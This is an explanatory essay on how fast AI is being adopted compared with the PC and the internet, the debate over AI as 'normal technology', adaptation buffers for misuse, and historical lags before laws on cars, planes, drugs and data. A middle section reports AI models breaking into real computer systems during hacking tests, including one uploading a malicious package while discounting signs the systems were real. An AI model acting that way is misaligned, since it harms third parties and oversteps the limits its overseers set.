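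AI also runs on devices that people already own. By 2022 about 97% of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a household with internet access, so nearly all of them could try ChatGPT on its first day, whereas people in the 1990s first needed a computer and a modem to get online. A rough way to correct for this difference is to count internet users as a share of computer users. Linear interpolation between survey years gives about 53% of adults using computers in 1997, when 20% used the internet, so about 38% of computer users were online two years after launch. The equivalent figure for AI is 46%. Three and a half years after launch, the same method gives about 56% for the internet and 64% for AI.

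Adjusting for access to devices cuts AI's lead over the internet from 25–30 percentage points to about 8. This suggests that most of the lead comes from the phones, computers and connections that were already in place. The calculation is crude. Computer users in the 1990s were probably the people keenest to go online, which raises the internet's figures, but those figures also include children and the elderly, which lowers them.

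AI could rank behind the PC if adoption were measured by hours of use instead of number of users. The 1984 questions were yes-or-no, so nobody knows what share of work time Americans then spent at computers. To match AI at 6.3% of all work hours, the 25% of workers who used a computer would have had to average ten hours on it in a 40-hour week. Many early users were secretaries and other office staff, who would typically have spent more time than that at a keyboard. At work, then, AI has probably reached more people than the computer had at the same age, but taken up less of their time.

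Time spent is a poorer measure of AI use than of word processor use, however. A typist had to sit at the machine for as long as the typing took, whereas a worker can give an AI agent a task in five minutes and leave it running for the afternoon. The survey counts the time a person spends using AI, so it will miss most of the agent's work. Epoch AI and Ipsos captured some of this work by asking 1,106 employed Americans in July 2026 whether AI now did all or nearly all of any task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. One in five said yes for at least one of ten tasks, most often analysing data, according to Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*.

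## Do AI's largest effects have to wait for wide adoption?

In most American occupations at least a fifth of workers use generative AI, but they use it for few of their tasks. If the technology affects society mainly through such use, its largest effects are still years away, and governments have those years to prepare. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity and the internet, which had large effects that took decades to arrive, and they expect AI to follow the same pattern.

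### The case that society has time

Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A new AI capability goes through separate stages before it changes society. Companies turn a method into a product, individuals start using the product, and organisations then change how they work.
2. Each stage has its own speed limit, which better methods do not remove.
3. Benefits and harms arise when people put AI to use, not when a laboratory develops it.
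4. So even very fast progress in laboratories leaves society time to adapt, and many points at which to intervene.

Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the stages with software. Large language models are the capability and an AI code editor is the product. Early adoption is individuals making simple apps with AI, and the final stage, adaptation, is "extreme personalization". Adaptation may also require changes that no single user can make, such as new laws. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising it are clear.

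They offer this as the median outcome and attach no probabilities. They also leave out military AI, because much of it is classified and it has its own dynamics.

The premise about harm depends on what counts as putting AI to use. Narayanan and Kapoor write that benefits and risks come with deployment. But deployment, in the sense of making a technology available, now takes a day. They themselves point out in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology that the internet reached people gradually, whereas a new AI capability reaches its users at once. If harm can begin at deployment, the premise leaves no extra time for governing AI. The extra time comes from diffusion, so the argument depends on the stronger claim that effects grow only as use spreads and deepens. That is true of only some of AI's effects.

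In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor said they were working on an in-depth analysis of how fast AI is diffusing. It seems not to have appeared. *At a glance* lists their most important essays up to August 2026 and does not include it. In November 2026 *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a non-profit research organisation called STABL and named the pace of AI diffusion among the subjects society needs evidence on. Narayanan and Kapoor are also expanding the essay into a book for 2027.

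### Can users skip the stages?

As evidence that the stages are separate, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model can pass a test without being much use at the job. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, which rewards recall of legal knowledge. Preparing a court filing takes judgement and has no single right answer, so it is hard to test, yet automating it would change the profession far more than automating recall. They argue that the only sure way to learn whether an application works is to build it and try it with professionals.

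Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), published by the AI Futures Project. The group also produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research until it far exceeds human abilities. Alexander argues that general models let people skip most of the stages. A hospital that wanted software to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars, connect the software to its records and train its doctors. A doctor who wants a second opinion can open ChatGPT. Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions deciding anything.

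In their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such figures combine risky uses with mundane ones. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor also think second opinions are a sensible use, because even an unreliable AI can catch errors.

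The two surveys reported 76% and 12% because they counted different things, and neither is recent. The 2026 data on American workers support each side on a different stage. People in laundries and law offices started using general chatbots without waiting for a product designed for them, so Alexander is right that the product stage can almost disappear. But few employees at organisations that have adopted AI are sure it has transformed their work. Adaptation, the slowest stage in Narayanan and Kapoor's account, has hardly begun in most workplaces.

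### Whose caution sets the pace?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that where mistakes can do serious harm, safety limits how fast AI is adopted. They reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime, and found that most relied on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. They also describe a sepsis predictor from Epic, a medical-records company, that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after they suspect an infection.

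Learning from experience is slow for the same reason. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, became better at chess than any human in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through practice and correction too, but their development took more than two decades because developers could expand driving on real roads only as far as safety allowed at each stage. Organisations also keep much of their knowledge in people's heads and may not want to share sensitive data with AI companies, so each may have to learn separately how to use AI for complex work.

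Alexander argues that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars have taken so long because current AI needs so much data, and future systems may need less. Alexander also objects that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most careful organisations, while the boldest will determine how fast AI is adopted. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released an update to its chatbot Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. xAI took it down briefly, and millions of people kept asking it questions afterwards.

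Whether cautious or bold adopters determine how soon AI has a large effect depends on the effect. Productivity and employment are measured across the whole economy, so a bold firm with a tiny share of the workforce cannot change them much until others follow. But one careless operator with enough reach can cause a serious accident. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an AI agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic data loss, though they consider such a concentration of power the bigger problem. They also admit that regulators responded slowly to social media algorithms, whose harms are hard to trace to a product.

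The boldest adopters of AI can be far ahead of other users. In 2026, nearly all of OpenAI's staff used Codex, while hardly any of its individual customers did. The wider economy had changed much less. The journalist Derek Thompson, who criticised Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the risks in May 2026, agreed with them about jobs. He pointed to average GDP growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in occupations that had seemed vulnerable. National averages can hide losses among particular groups, such as young people looking for a first job, so they are better evidence against sudden mass unemployment than against harm to some workers.

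Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a talk to historians in November, likewise finds that people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". One critic, the blogger oliviahelens, writes in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but objects that a slow change can still alter what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. That objection is about the size of the change, so the speed of diffusion cannot settle it.

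### AI research inside laboratories

Alexander's larger claim is that the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and the military. An AI company can use its own tools without waiting for anyone else to adopt them. Its staff know the tools well, few regulations restrict how it uses them, and it can use a new model before the public has heard of it. If AI speeds up the development of better AI, each generation could help build the next, a process known as recursive self-improvement. In 2025 Alexander and his colleagues expected this to begin within two to ten years.

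The best figures on how much AI research agents can do come from OpenAI. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that success varied widely with the type of work. Agents managed 79% of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code for inference, which means running a finished model for its users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users up to $23,000.

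These figures imply a useful but limited gain. If a researcher's work consisted entirely of such tasks and the agents' share took none of the researcher's time, the researcher would still have to do the other 54%, and would finish 1.85 times as fast (1 divided by 0.54). Checking the agents' work and waiting for experiments would reduce that gain. But the agents may also run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for, which this calculation leaves out. The 46% also depends on which tasks staff hand over. It overstates how much of the work agents can do if staff pick tasks they expect an agent to finish, and it understates the progress since March if staff hand over harder tasks as the agents improve.

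Completing a whole research project is a harder test. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI evaluation in which leading models had to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, although the models had thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. So far the evaluation covers only one paper, so it doesn't show how the models would do on an easier or harder discovery.

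Kapoor was one of the researchers behind another such test, which Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), the Chinese version of a *Nature* news report, describes. The team gave an AI system built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. One question was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was how to detect faults in a type of neural network. For each, the system had six days and $3,000 of computing to do the research and write a paper, which the researchers who had written the original paper then marked.

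The authors gave the two AI papers 2 and 1 out of 6. The system did the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments within days, and caught its own fabrications. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, did not go back when a method failed, and left much of its time and computing budget unused. Some other researchers thought tighter controls on the system would have fixed part of this. Two papers are a small sample, the markers were judging rivals to their own work, and Kapoor had a public position to defend. Newer models have come out since. The test is still good evidence that in mid-2026 an AI system could be good at engineering without having good research judgement.

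Ben Lorica, who writes the newsletter Gradient Flow, reports that a small team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The team used internal data on released and unreleased models.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that laboratories use AI heavily, but deny that self-improvement alone would lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie partly outside those systems. For example, even with a better model, finding out whether a drug works requires experiments on people, and societies limit how fast such experiments can grow. Alexander replies that a sufficiently capable AI could remove some of these obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to reduce bureaucracy.

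Nobody can test that disagreement yet because no such system exists. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in their newsletter that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement arrives. In a July talk to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. A rising completion rate on short tasks is the kind of trend that would come before a discontinuity, but it is not one itself.

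Government use of AI can also have large effects before adoption is wide. In April 2025, news outlets reported that American officials might have used a chatbot to get the formula for new import tariffs, because several popular models recommended the same calculation. The government denied it but would not say who had done the calculation. The claim remains unproven, but it illustrates how one official's chatbot session could affect millions of people who never use AI. An hour of such use would barely change the results of a survey of work time.

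### Break-ins during testing

In 2026 several AI models caused harm while their developers were still testing them, or before the developers had released them for that task. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models' instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted signs that the systems were real. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

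CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a case similar to Anthropic's, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, an article from the legal research institute LawAI, covers an incident between OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as well as a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

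Narayanan and Kapoor expected dangerous behaviour to show up in low-stakes settings, long before anyone gave a system important decisions to make. The hacking tests were meant to be such a setting, but the error exposed other people's computers to them. These break-ins happened without any customer adopting anything, so they contradict the premise that harm comes only with use. They fit better with another of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, that the main defence against AI that acts against its developer's intentions is protecting the systems it might attack.

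### Hacking with few users

A criminal or a spy agency can use AI to cause great harm without reorganising an industry. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), their reply to Thompson. They say that slow diffusion supports only their forecast about jobs and the economy, and that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their confidence about misuse comes from a separate argument, that defenders can use the same AI and that society can get better at withstanding attacks.

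Kapoor and Narayanan's precedent is the fuzzer, a program that bombards software with unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Although anyone can download them, they became mainly a defensive tool, partly because defenders can test their own systems more thoroughly than outsiders can. Kapoor and Narayanan also recall a period during the adjustment when 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines.

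The history of fuzzers is only a partial guide to the newest models. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability, so that they could secure their software first through a programme called Project Glasswing. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Fuzzers find flaws, but an attacker still has to turn a flaw into a working break-in, so their history is least relevant to exploiting flaws, the skill in which Mythos Preview improved most.

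Kapoor and Narayanan think the danger is greatest for organisations with weak defences, such as schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. They call Project Glasswing important but insufficient.

An attack using AI needs only one capable actor, while protection requires thousands of organisations to change their practices, which happens slowly. Slow adoption gives workers time to adjust to AI, but it also leaves hospitals exposed to attacks for longer.

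Kapoor and Narayanan see biological weapons as a different case. AI makes the necessary information easier to get but leaves other barriers largely in place. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and master practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Authorities can also intervene at those points, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. A biological attack therefore depends less on access to AI than a cyberattack does, though this is less reassuring about a state or a trained biologist who already has the equipment.

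### The adaptation buffer

When an AI capability is dangerous even if only a few people use it, the useful measure of the time available is the adaptation buffer, the time between the first AI system with that capability and cheap, wide access to it. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, introduced the term in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). While only a few well-funded companies have the capability, everyone else can prepare for it to spread.

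*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why such an interval exists. Better chips and algorithms steadily reduce the cost of training a model to a given level. More developers can then afford to reach that level, which the paper calls the access effect. The leading companies can also use the same improvements to train more capable models with the same money, which it calls the performance effect. The leaders therefore tend to discover a dangerous capability first, and the buffer is the time until others reach it.

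A common way to estimate it is to measure how far the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and put the gap on 3 December at about three months. The leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Epoch AI found that the gap for hacking was about twice Raschka's overall figure. Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate in May, "at most a few months", fits Raschka's figure better than Epoch's.

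Both gaps differ somewhat from the buffer because they are measured from when a closed model becomes available for comparison, and a company may have had the capability internally for months by then. Counting from the first system would lengthen the buffer. Ending the count at the first wide access could shorten it, because the public can often use a powerful closed model before an open-weight rival exists. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview restricted from April, then on 9 June released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Ordinary users therefore waited about two months, but someone who wants the hacking ability without the safeguards must wait until they fail or an open-weight equivalent appears.

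Based on the gap Epoch AI measured, an open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would be expected in October or November 2026. It could take longer, since Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend. Open-weight models may also be further behind than their test scores suggest, if their developers tune them to do well on popular tests. Even after a large model is released for download, people need to buy or rent expensive hardware to run it.

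The value of a buffer measured in months depends on how quickly AI improves. If research speeds up inside laboratories, a three-month gap would cover a larger difference in ability than it does now. The leaders would have a greater advantage over everyone else, and defenders would have the same three months to prepare for a bigger jump.

Six or seven months is also very short compared with the time organisations take to change. Suppose that 10% of hospitals already use AI to look for holes in their own systems, and that the practice spreads as fast as generative AI has among Americans since 2024, with a diffusion speed k of 0.40. After six and a half months, 12% of hospitals would be using it. Even with a k of 1, the highest value that Greene and colleagues considered plausible for any technology, the share would reach only 16%. Some defences can spread faster, because a software company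 can fix a flaw once and send the update to millions of machines. A restricted release to such companies therefore protects many people who take no action themselves, but it does much less for a hospital that runs old equipment no company still updates.

### Sorting the effects

The table sorts the main effects by the kind of adoption they need. Many need more than one kind, so the second column lists the kind that matters most.

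| Effect | Depends mainly on | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence on AI companions, and delusions that flattering chatbots encourage | Many users | How many people turn to chatbots regularly, and how the companies design them |
| Higher productivity across the economy | Deep use in organisations | Reorganising work and training staff |
| Job losses across whole occupations | Deep use in organisations | The same, plus the tasks that AI cannot yet do |
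| Biased or unsafe automated decisions in hospitals and courts | Deep use in organisations | Testing, legal liability and existing safety rules |
| Faster AI research | One capable actor | Computing power and weak research judgement |
| Break-ins by AI models during tests | One capable actor | How well developers isolate their tests |
| Hacking by criminals or states | One capable actor | Access to a capable model, and the target's defences |
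| Biological attack | One capable actor | Materials, equipment and practical skill |
| Government decisions that rely on a chatbot's advice | One capable actor | Review by other officials |

Faster AI research is the hardest of these effects to classify. It needs only one company, but that company's staff must use AI deeply and reorganize their work around it, just as staff at other firms must. Mass surveillance is similar because one government can decide on it, but many of its agencies have to carry it out.

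While few people have a capable model, the danger from AI-assisted hacking comes from a small number of skilled attackers. Once an open-weight equivalent is cheap to run, the danger also comes from many unskilled attackers, and the harm starts to grow with the number of users.

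## How long have laws taken to follow earlier technologies?

An adaptation buffer of six or seven months helps lawmakers only if they can agree on rules and enforce them in that time, and the usual view is that they need far longer. The American sociologist William Ogburn made the classic case for this view in 1922. According to the encyclopedia entry *Cultural Lag*, he argued that when one part of a culture changes faster than others that depend on it, a period of "maladjustment" follows. Usually technology changes first, and the customs, institutions and laws that people need to live with it change later. Ogburn allowed for exceptions, such as early Buddhist India, where religion drove change in other areas.

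### From cultural lag to the pacing problem

Ogburn's main test was compensation for industrial accidents in the United States. Under the common law, an injured worker had to sue the employer and prove negligence. That was tolerable on farms and in small workshops, where accidents were few, but it failed once factories, mines and railways injured many people. Ogburn had no accident figures for the early years, so he applied a 1913 death rate, about one per thousand workers, to the 3.5 million men in industrial jobs in 1870, which gives an estimate of 3,500 deaths that year. He concluded that the country had needed automatic compensation since some time between 1850 and 1870. States began to pass lasting compensation laws only after 1910, and Ogburn put the lag at about half a century.

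US states adopted workers' compensation laws quickly once they began. Five had such laws in force at the start of 1912, and 42 of the 48 had them ten years later. Germany and Austria, which had much the same machines, had passed theirs in the 1880s, a generation earlier. The pace of technology cannot explain that difference, so politics and legal tradition probably do.

Ogburn could date the end of the lag from the statutes, but he had to judge for himself when it began. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* reports that the idea of cultural lag stayed popular from the 1920s through the 1950s even though critics attacked it as subjective.

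The idea that law lags behind technology is now called the "pacing problem". In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant (2011) argues that technologies are developing ever faster while the law is, if anything, slowing down, because legislatures are gridlocked, agencies struggle to write rules and courts take years. He says this leaves some problems under obsolete rules and others without any meaningful rules. In *The Bridge* (2018), Adam Thierer, an advocate of light regulation, traces a similar idea to a 2009 book by Larry Downes, who held that technology changes exponentially while legal systems change incrementally.

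Ogburn's claim requires only that law come later than technology, which could be true even if the delay had stayed the same for two centuries. Marchant makes the stronger claim that the delay is growing, and testing that requires dated examples from different periods.

### Four stages, and the American car

Governance lag, the wait until enforceable rules meet a need, has at least four stages. People must recognise the problem, a legislature must pass a law, officials must usually write detailed rules under it, and somebody must enforce them. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), an article about AI that controls machines in the physical world, divides the lag into observational, institutional and distributive parts. The observational lag corresponds to the first stage, and the institutional lag roughly covers the rest. The distributive lag is the time before help reaches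 the people who bear the losses, such as Ogburn's injured workers.

The stages can differ greatly in length, as they did for American cars. By the mid-1920s more than 20,000 people a year were dying on the country's roads, so everyone in Congress must have known about the danger. But there was little agreement that car design was partly to blame, and as late as 1966 manufacturers still pointed to driver error and bad roads. According to the University of Delaware Library, two things changed the debate. In November 1965 the consumer activist Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused manufacturers of putting style before safety. The National Safety Council then estimated that car accidents had killed 49,000 people in 1965.

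The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act took about six months to become law. The committee chairmen introduced the administration's bills on 2 March 1966, the Senate passed its version by 76 votes to 0 in June, and the House followed in August by 371 to 0. President Johnson signed the act on 9 September. Congress had made the bill tougher, as the original would have let the government decide whether to set standards at all.

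Writing the first rules took even less time. The encyclopedia entry *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* gives the deadline for the initial standards as 31 January 1967, less than five months after the signing. The standards applied from the 1968 models onwards, according to Daugherty in an article on Nader's campaign. If the need for a federal law dates from the mid-1920s, the lag was about 40 years, of which passing the law and writing the first rules took less than one year.

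The standards for new cars did not make the cars already on the road safer. *Historical Statistics of the United States Millennial Edition Online* lists 78.1 million registered automobiles in 1966, the year the law passed. Congress also ordered standards for used vehicles, but features such as collapsible steering columns could spread only as people replaced their cars. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Household Vehicle Ownership* (2015) reports that 21.5% of households had no vehicle in 1960 and 17.5% had none in 1970, which implies that about 81% had at least one in 1966.

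### Planes, medicines, nuclear energy and personal data

The United States passed a federal aviation law when hardly anyone flew. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and the Air Commerce Act became law 23 years later, on 20 May 1926. Britain had introduced rules in 1920 and the Soviet Union in 1921. These dates come from a reader's comment on *Regulatory lags for new technology*, a set of notes written in 2013. Accidents were frequent, especially among the travelling stunt pilots of the 1920s, but the push for a law came largely from the industry, whose leaders believed aviation could not reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards. American airlines carried only about 6,000 passengers in 1926, in a country of some 117 million people.

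Medicines have no single date of invention, so the lag has to be measured from a particular drug. The first sulfa drug, an early treatment for bacterial infections, went on sale in 1935. In the autumn of 1937 an American company sold a liquid version dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. The law had not required the company to test it for safety. A bill to tighten the rules had been before Congress since 1933, and within nine months of the deaths it became the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

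Thalidomide prompted the next big change. The sedative went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The manufacturer withdrew it there in late 1961, and in October 1962 the US Congress required drug companies to prove that their products were effective as well as safe. The new rule had little to do with the harm thalidomide had caused. The drug never went on general sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration, had used the powers in the 1938 law to hold up its approval. Senators had been working on a drug bill since 1959, largely out of concern about prices, and the scandal gave them the votes to pass it. Enforcement took far longer, because the agency had to review the effectiveness of thousands of medicines approved since 1938, and it was still finishing in the 1980s.

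Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946, eight years after the discovery of fission and one year after the bombing of Hiroshima. Kreps (2024), in *Mapping the Regulatory Landscape for New Technologies*, explains that a new law was needed because no existing one covered so novel a weapon. The act put nuclear energy under civilian control and created the Atomic Energy Commission to manage it. The government had built the technology and was its only American user, so this case is a poor guide to products that private companies sell.

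The European Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in January 2012 without a comparable disaster to prompt it, mainly because the existing rules dated from 1995 and member states applied them differently. The EU adopted the regulation in April 2016 and gave companies until May 2018 to comply. Legislating and the transition period together took more than six years, compared with less than a year for the first American car standards. Nearly nine in ten EU households had internet access when the rules began to apply. The first large fine, €50 million against Google, followed in January 2019.

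| Law | Lag counted from | Lag in years | Use when the law came | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US car safety law, 1966 | Karl Benz's patent, 1886 | 80 | About 81% of households had a vehicle | Nader's book and a record of 49,000 deaths a year |
| Air Commerce Act, 1926 | The Wright brothers' flight, 1903 | 23 | About one airline passenger for every 20,000 Americans | Accidents and lobbying by the industry |
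| US drug safety law, 1938 | First sulfa drug on sale, 1935 | 3 | A few hundred people had taken the poisonous version | More than 100 deaths |
| US drug effectiveness law, 1962 | Thalidomide on sale, 1957 | 5 | About 20,000 Americans, in trials | Birth defects, mostly abroad |
| Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | Discovery of fission, 1938 | 8 | No households | The atomic bomb |
| GDPR, applied 2018 | Internet open to all commercial traffic, 1995 | 23 | Nearly nine in ten EU households online | Outdated and uneven rules |

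The share of people using a technology does not seem to determine when a law passes, since these laws came both when almost everyone was a user and when almost nobody was. Deaths that people could trace to one product led to a law within a year, even when few had used it, but deaths spread over decades of driving did not. Kreps explains this with "fire alarm" oversight, a theory that members of Congress wait for the public or an interest group to raise the alarm instead of looking for problems themselves. Americans rarely raise the alarm about technology, which does not appear among the top concerns they have named to Gallup over the past two decades.

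### Choosing the first law

States had regulated cars and drivers since the beginning of the twentieth century, so the 80-year lag for cars doesn't mean that Americans drove for 80 years without rules. In the table below, the registration dates come from SlashGear's *Here's Why Your Grandparents Didn't Learn How To Drive Like You Did*, the early licensing dates from Nix (2016), *When was the first U.S. driver's license issued?*, and the dates for all states from the Federal Highway Administration.

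| What counts as the first law | Year | Years after Benz's patent |
|---|---|---|
| First state registers vehicles | 1901 | 15 |
| First states require a driver's licence | 1903 | 17 |
| First state requires a driving exam | 1908 | 22 |
| All states register vehicles | 1918 | 32 |
| All states license drivers | 1954 | 68 |
| All states examine new drivers | 1959 | 73 |
| Federal safety law for new cars | 1966 | 80 |

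All seven dates are defensible, and the longest lag is more than five times the shortest. Even within one state, a law can exist for decades before it does much. Missouri required a licence from 1903 but did not examine drivers until 49 years later, in 1952, according to the federal table *Year of First State Driver License Law and First Driver Examination* (1997).

The earlier registration and licensing laws applied to owners and drivers, while the 1966 act applied to manufacturers. The date to use therefore depends on whether the question is when drivers first faced rules (1903) or when Congress first made car companies meet safety standards (1966).

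Lawmakers often regulate the effects of a technology rather than the technology itself. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* points out that American railway law dealt with rates and worker safety, and telegraph law with fair access. If only laws written about a device count, the lag will look long wherever legislators preferred to regulate its effects.

The starting date changes the result just as much, as it did in the adoption charts. A table of "regulatory lag" in Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, gives aviation 30 to 40 years, from its first major impact in the 1920s to comprehensive regulation in the 1950s or 1960s. Counting only to the Air Commerce Act would cut that to six years at most. The table also gives nuclear power 20 to 30 years, from the 1950s to the 1970s, although Congress had opened the field to private companies under federal licence in 1954,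 three years before the first full-scale American nuclear power station began operating.

### Has the lag shortened?

In order of starting date, the lags in the table of six laws are 80, 23, 3, 8, 5 and 23 years. They fall steeply until the middle of the twentieth century and then rise again, but the rise depends on treating the GDPR as the first law. The EU had adopted a data protection directive in October 1995, a few months after the American government opened the internet fully to commercial traffic. Counting that directive instead cuts the last lag to zero and makes governance seem to have become much faster. Longterm Wiki argues that institutions are falling further behind, but its own figures also fall, from 60–70 years for cars to 20–30 for the internet.

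With so few cases, an author can produce almost any trend without using a false date. Suppose each of five technologies has three defensible starting dates and three defensible first laws. Each technology then has nine possible lags, and the five together allow 9⁵, or 59,049, different tables. Lags will shrink over time in some of these tables and grow in others.

The choice of cases is also a problem. People remember cars and thalidomide because famous laws followed. A list of completed laws leaves out technologies for which lawmakers never acted, either because no rules were needed or because they couldn't agree. Kreps noted in May 2024 that Congress had never passed a law on how social media companies moderate content, about two decades after Facebook began. Leaving out lags that haven't ended makes recent lags look shorter than they are, the same truncation bias that affects measures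 of the speed of technology.

*Regulatory lags for new technology* says that researchers have rarely compiled data on these delays, and offers rough estimates for three more cases. Hackers began manipulating the American telephone system in the 1960s, and Congress passed its main computer crime law about two decades later, in the mid-1980s. For driverless cars, the delay was six years, from a successful desert race in 2005 to a Nevada law in 2011, though that law left the hard questions of liability open. High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares in fractions of a second, became possible in 1998 and still had no American legislation in 2013, when the notes were written.

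Yet regulators acted quickly on automated trading. After share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes on 6 May 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission published new rules for halting trading on 10 June, five weeks later. It did not need new legislation because it already had the legal power. Acting this fast meant that the rules at first covered only some shares and left out many related products. That interval was far shorter than any in the table, which suggests that whether an agency already has authority matters more than the decade in which a problem appears.

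Marchant may still be right that some stages have slowed. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* describes how procedures and legal risks have accumulated until American agencies often issue guidance instead of formal rules. Margan's *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1* notes that regulators may spend months or years drafting a rule before the public sees the first version. Part of the wait is deliberate, because officials want to understand a technology before they set rules for it. A fair test of Marchant's claim would follow one stage over many decades, such as the time agencies take to write rules after Congress tells them to. The dates collected here are too few and too mixed for that, and they show no reliable trend in either direction.

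### The objection that law does not lag

Some scholars reject the idea that law follows technology. Sheila Jasanoff, who founded Harvard's programme in science and technology studies, gave a lecture series on this in Oxford in November 2025. According to the abstract in the University of Oxford's *Clarendon Law Lectures 2025-26*, the belief that inventions come first and norms afterwards "profoundly misrepresents" how science, technology and law are related. Jasanoff holds that law and science shape each other from the start. She also questions the assumption that invention always serves the public good, and the political theories that justify legal protection for inventors, according to Oxford Law Blogs' *Science, Technology and the Law* (2026), which discusses a podcast interview with her.

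Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876, before he had any customers, and the patent let him control who could sell one. Quantum technologies have no real market yet, but patents, export controls and government purchasing already determine who has access to them, writes Anh Nguyen of the University of Amsterdam in an article for UTS (2026), an Australian university. Nguyen warns that by the time a technology matures, people may take such arrangements for granted and forget that they were political choices. *What if law shaped technologies?* (Kritikos, 2018), a podcast article from the European Parliament's research service, likewise argues that technology never operates outside a legal context.

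General law also covers new products. *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?* (Bennett Moses, 2007) mentions tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, being applied to the rise of industry, and contract law being applied to online shopping. In 1916, half a century before Congress legislated on car safety standards, New York's highest court held Buick liable to a driver hurt by a defective wheel, even though he had bought the car from a dealer.

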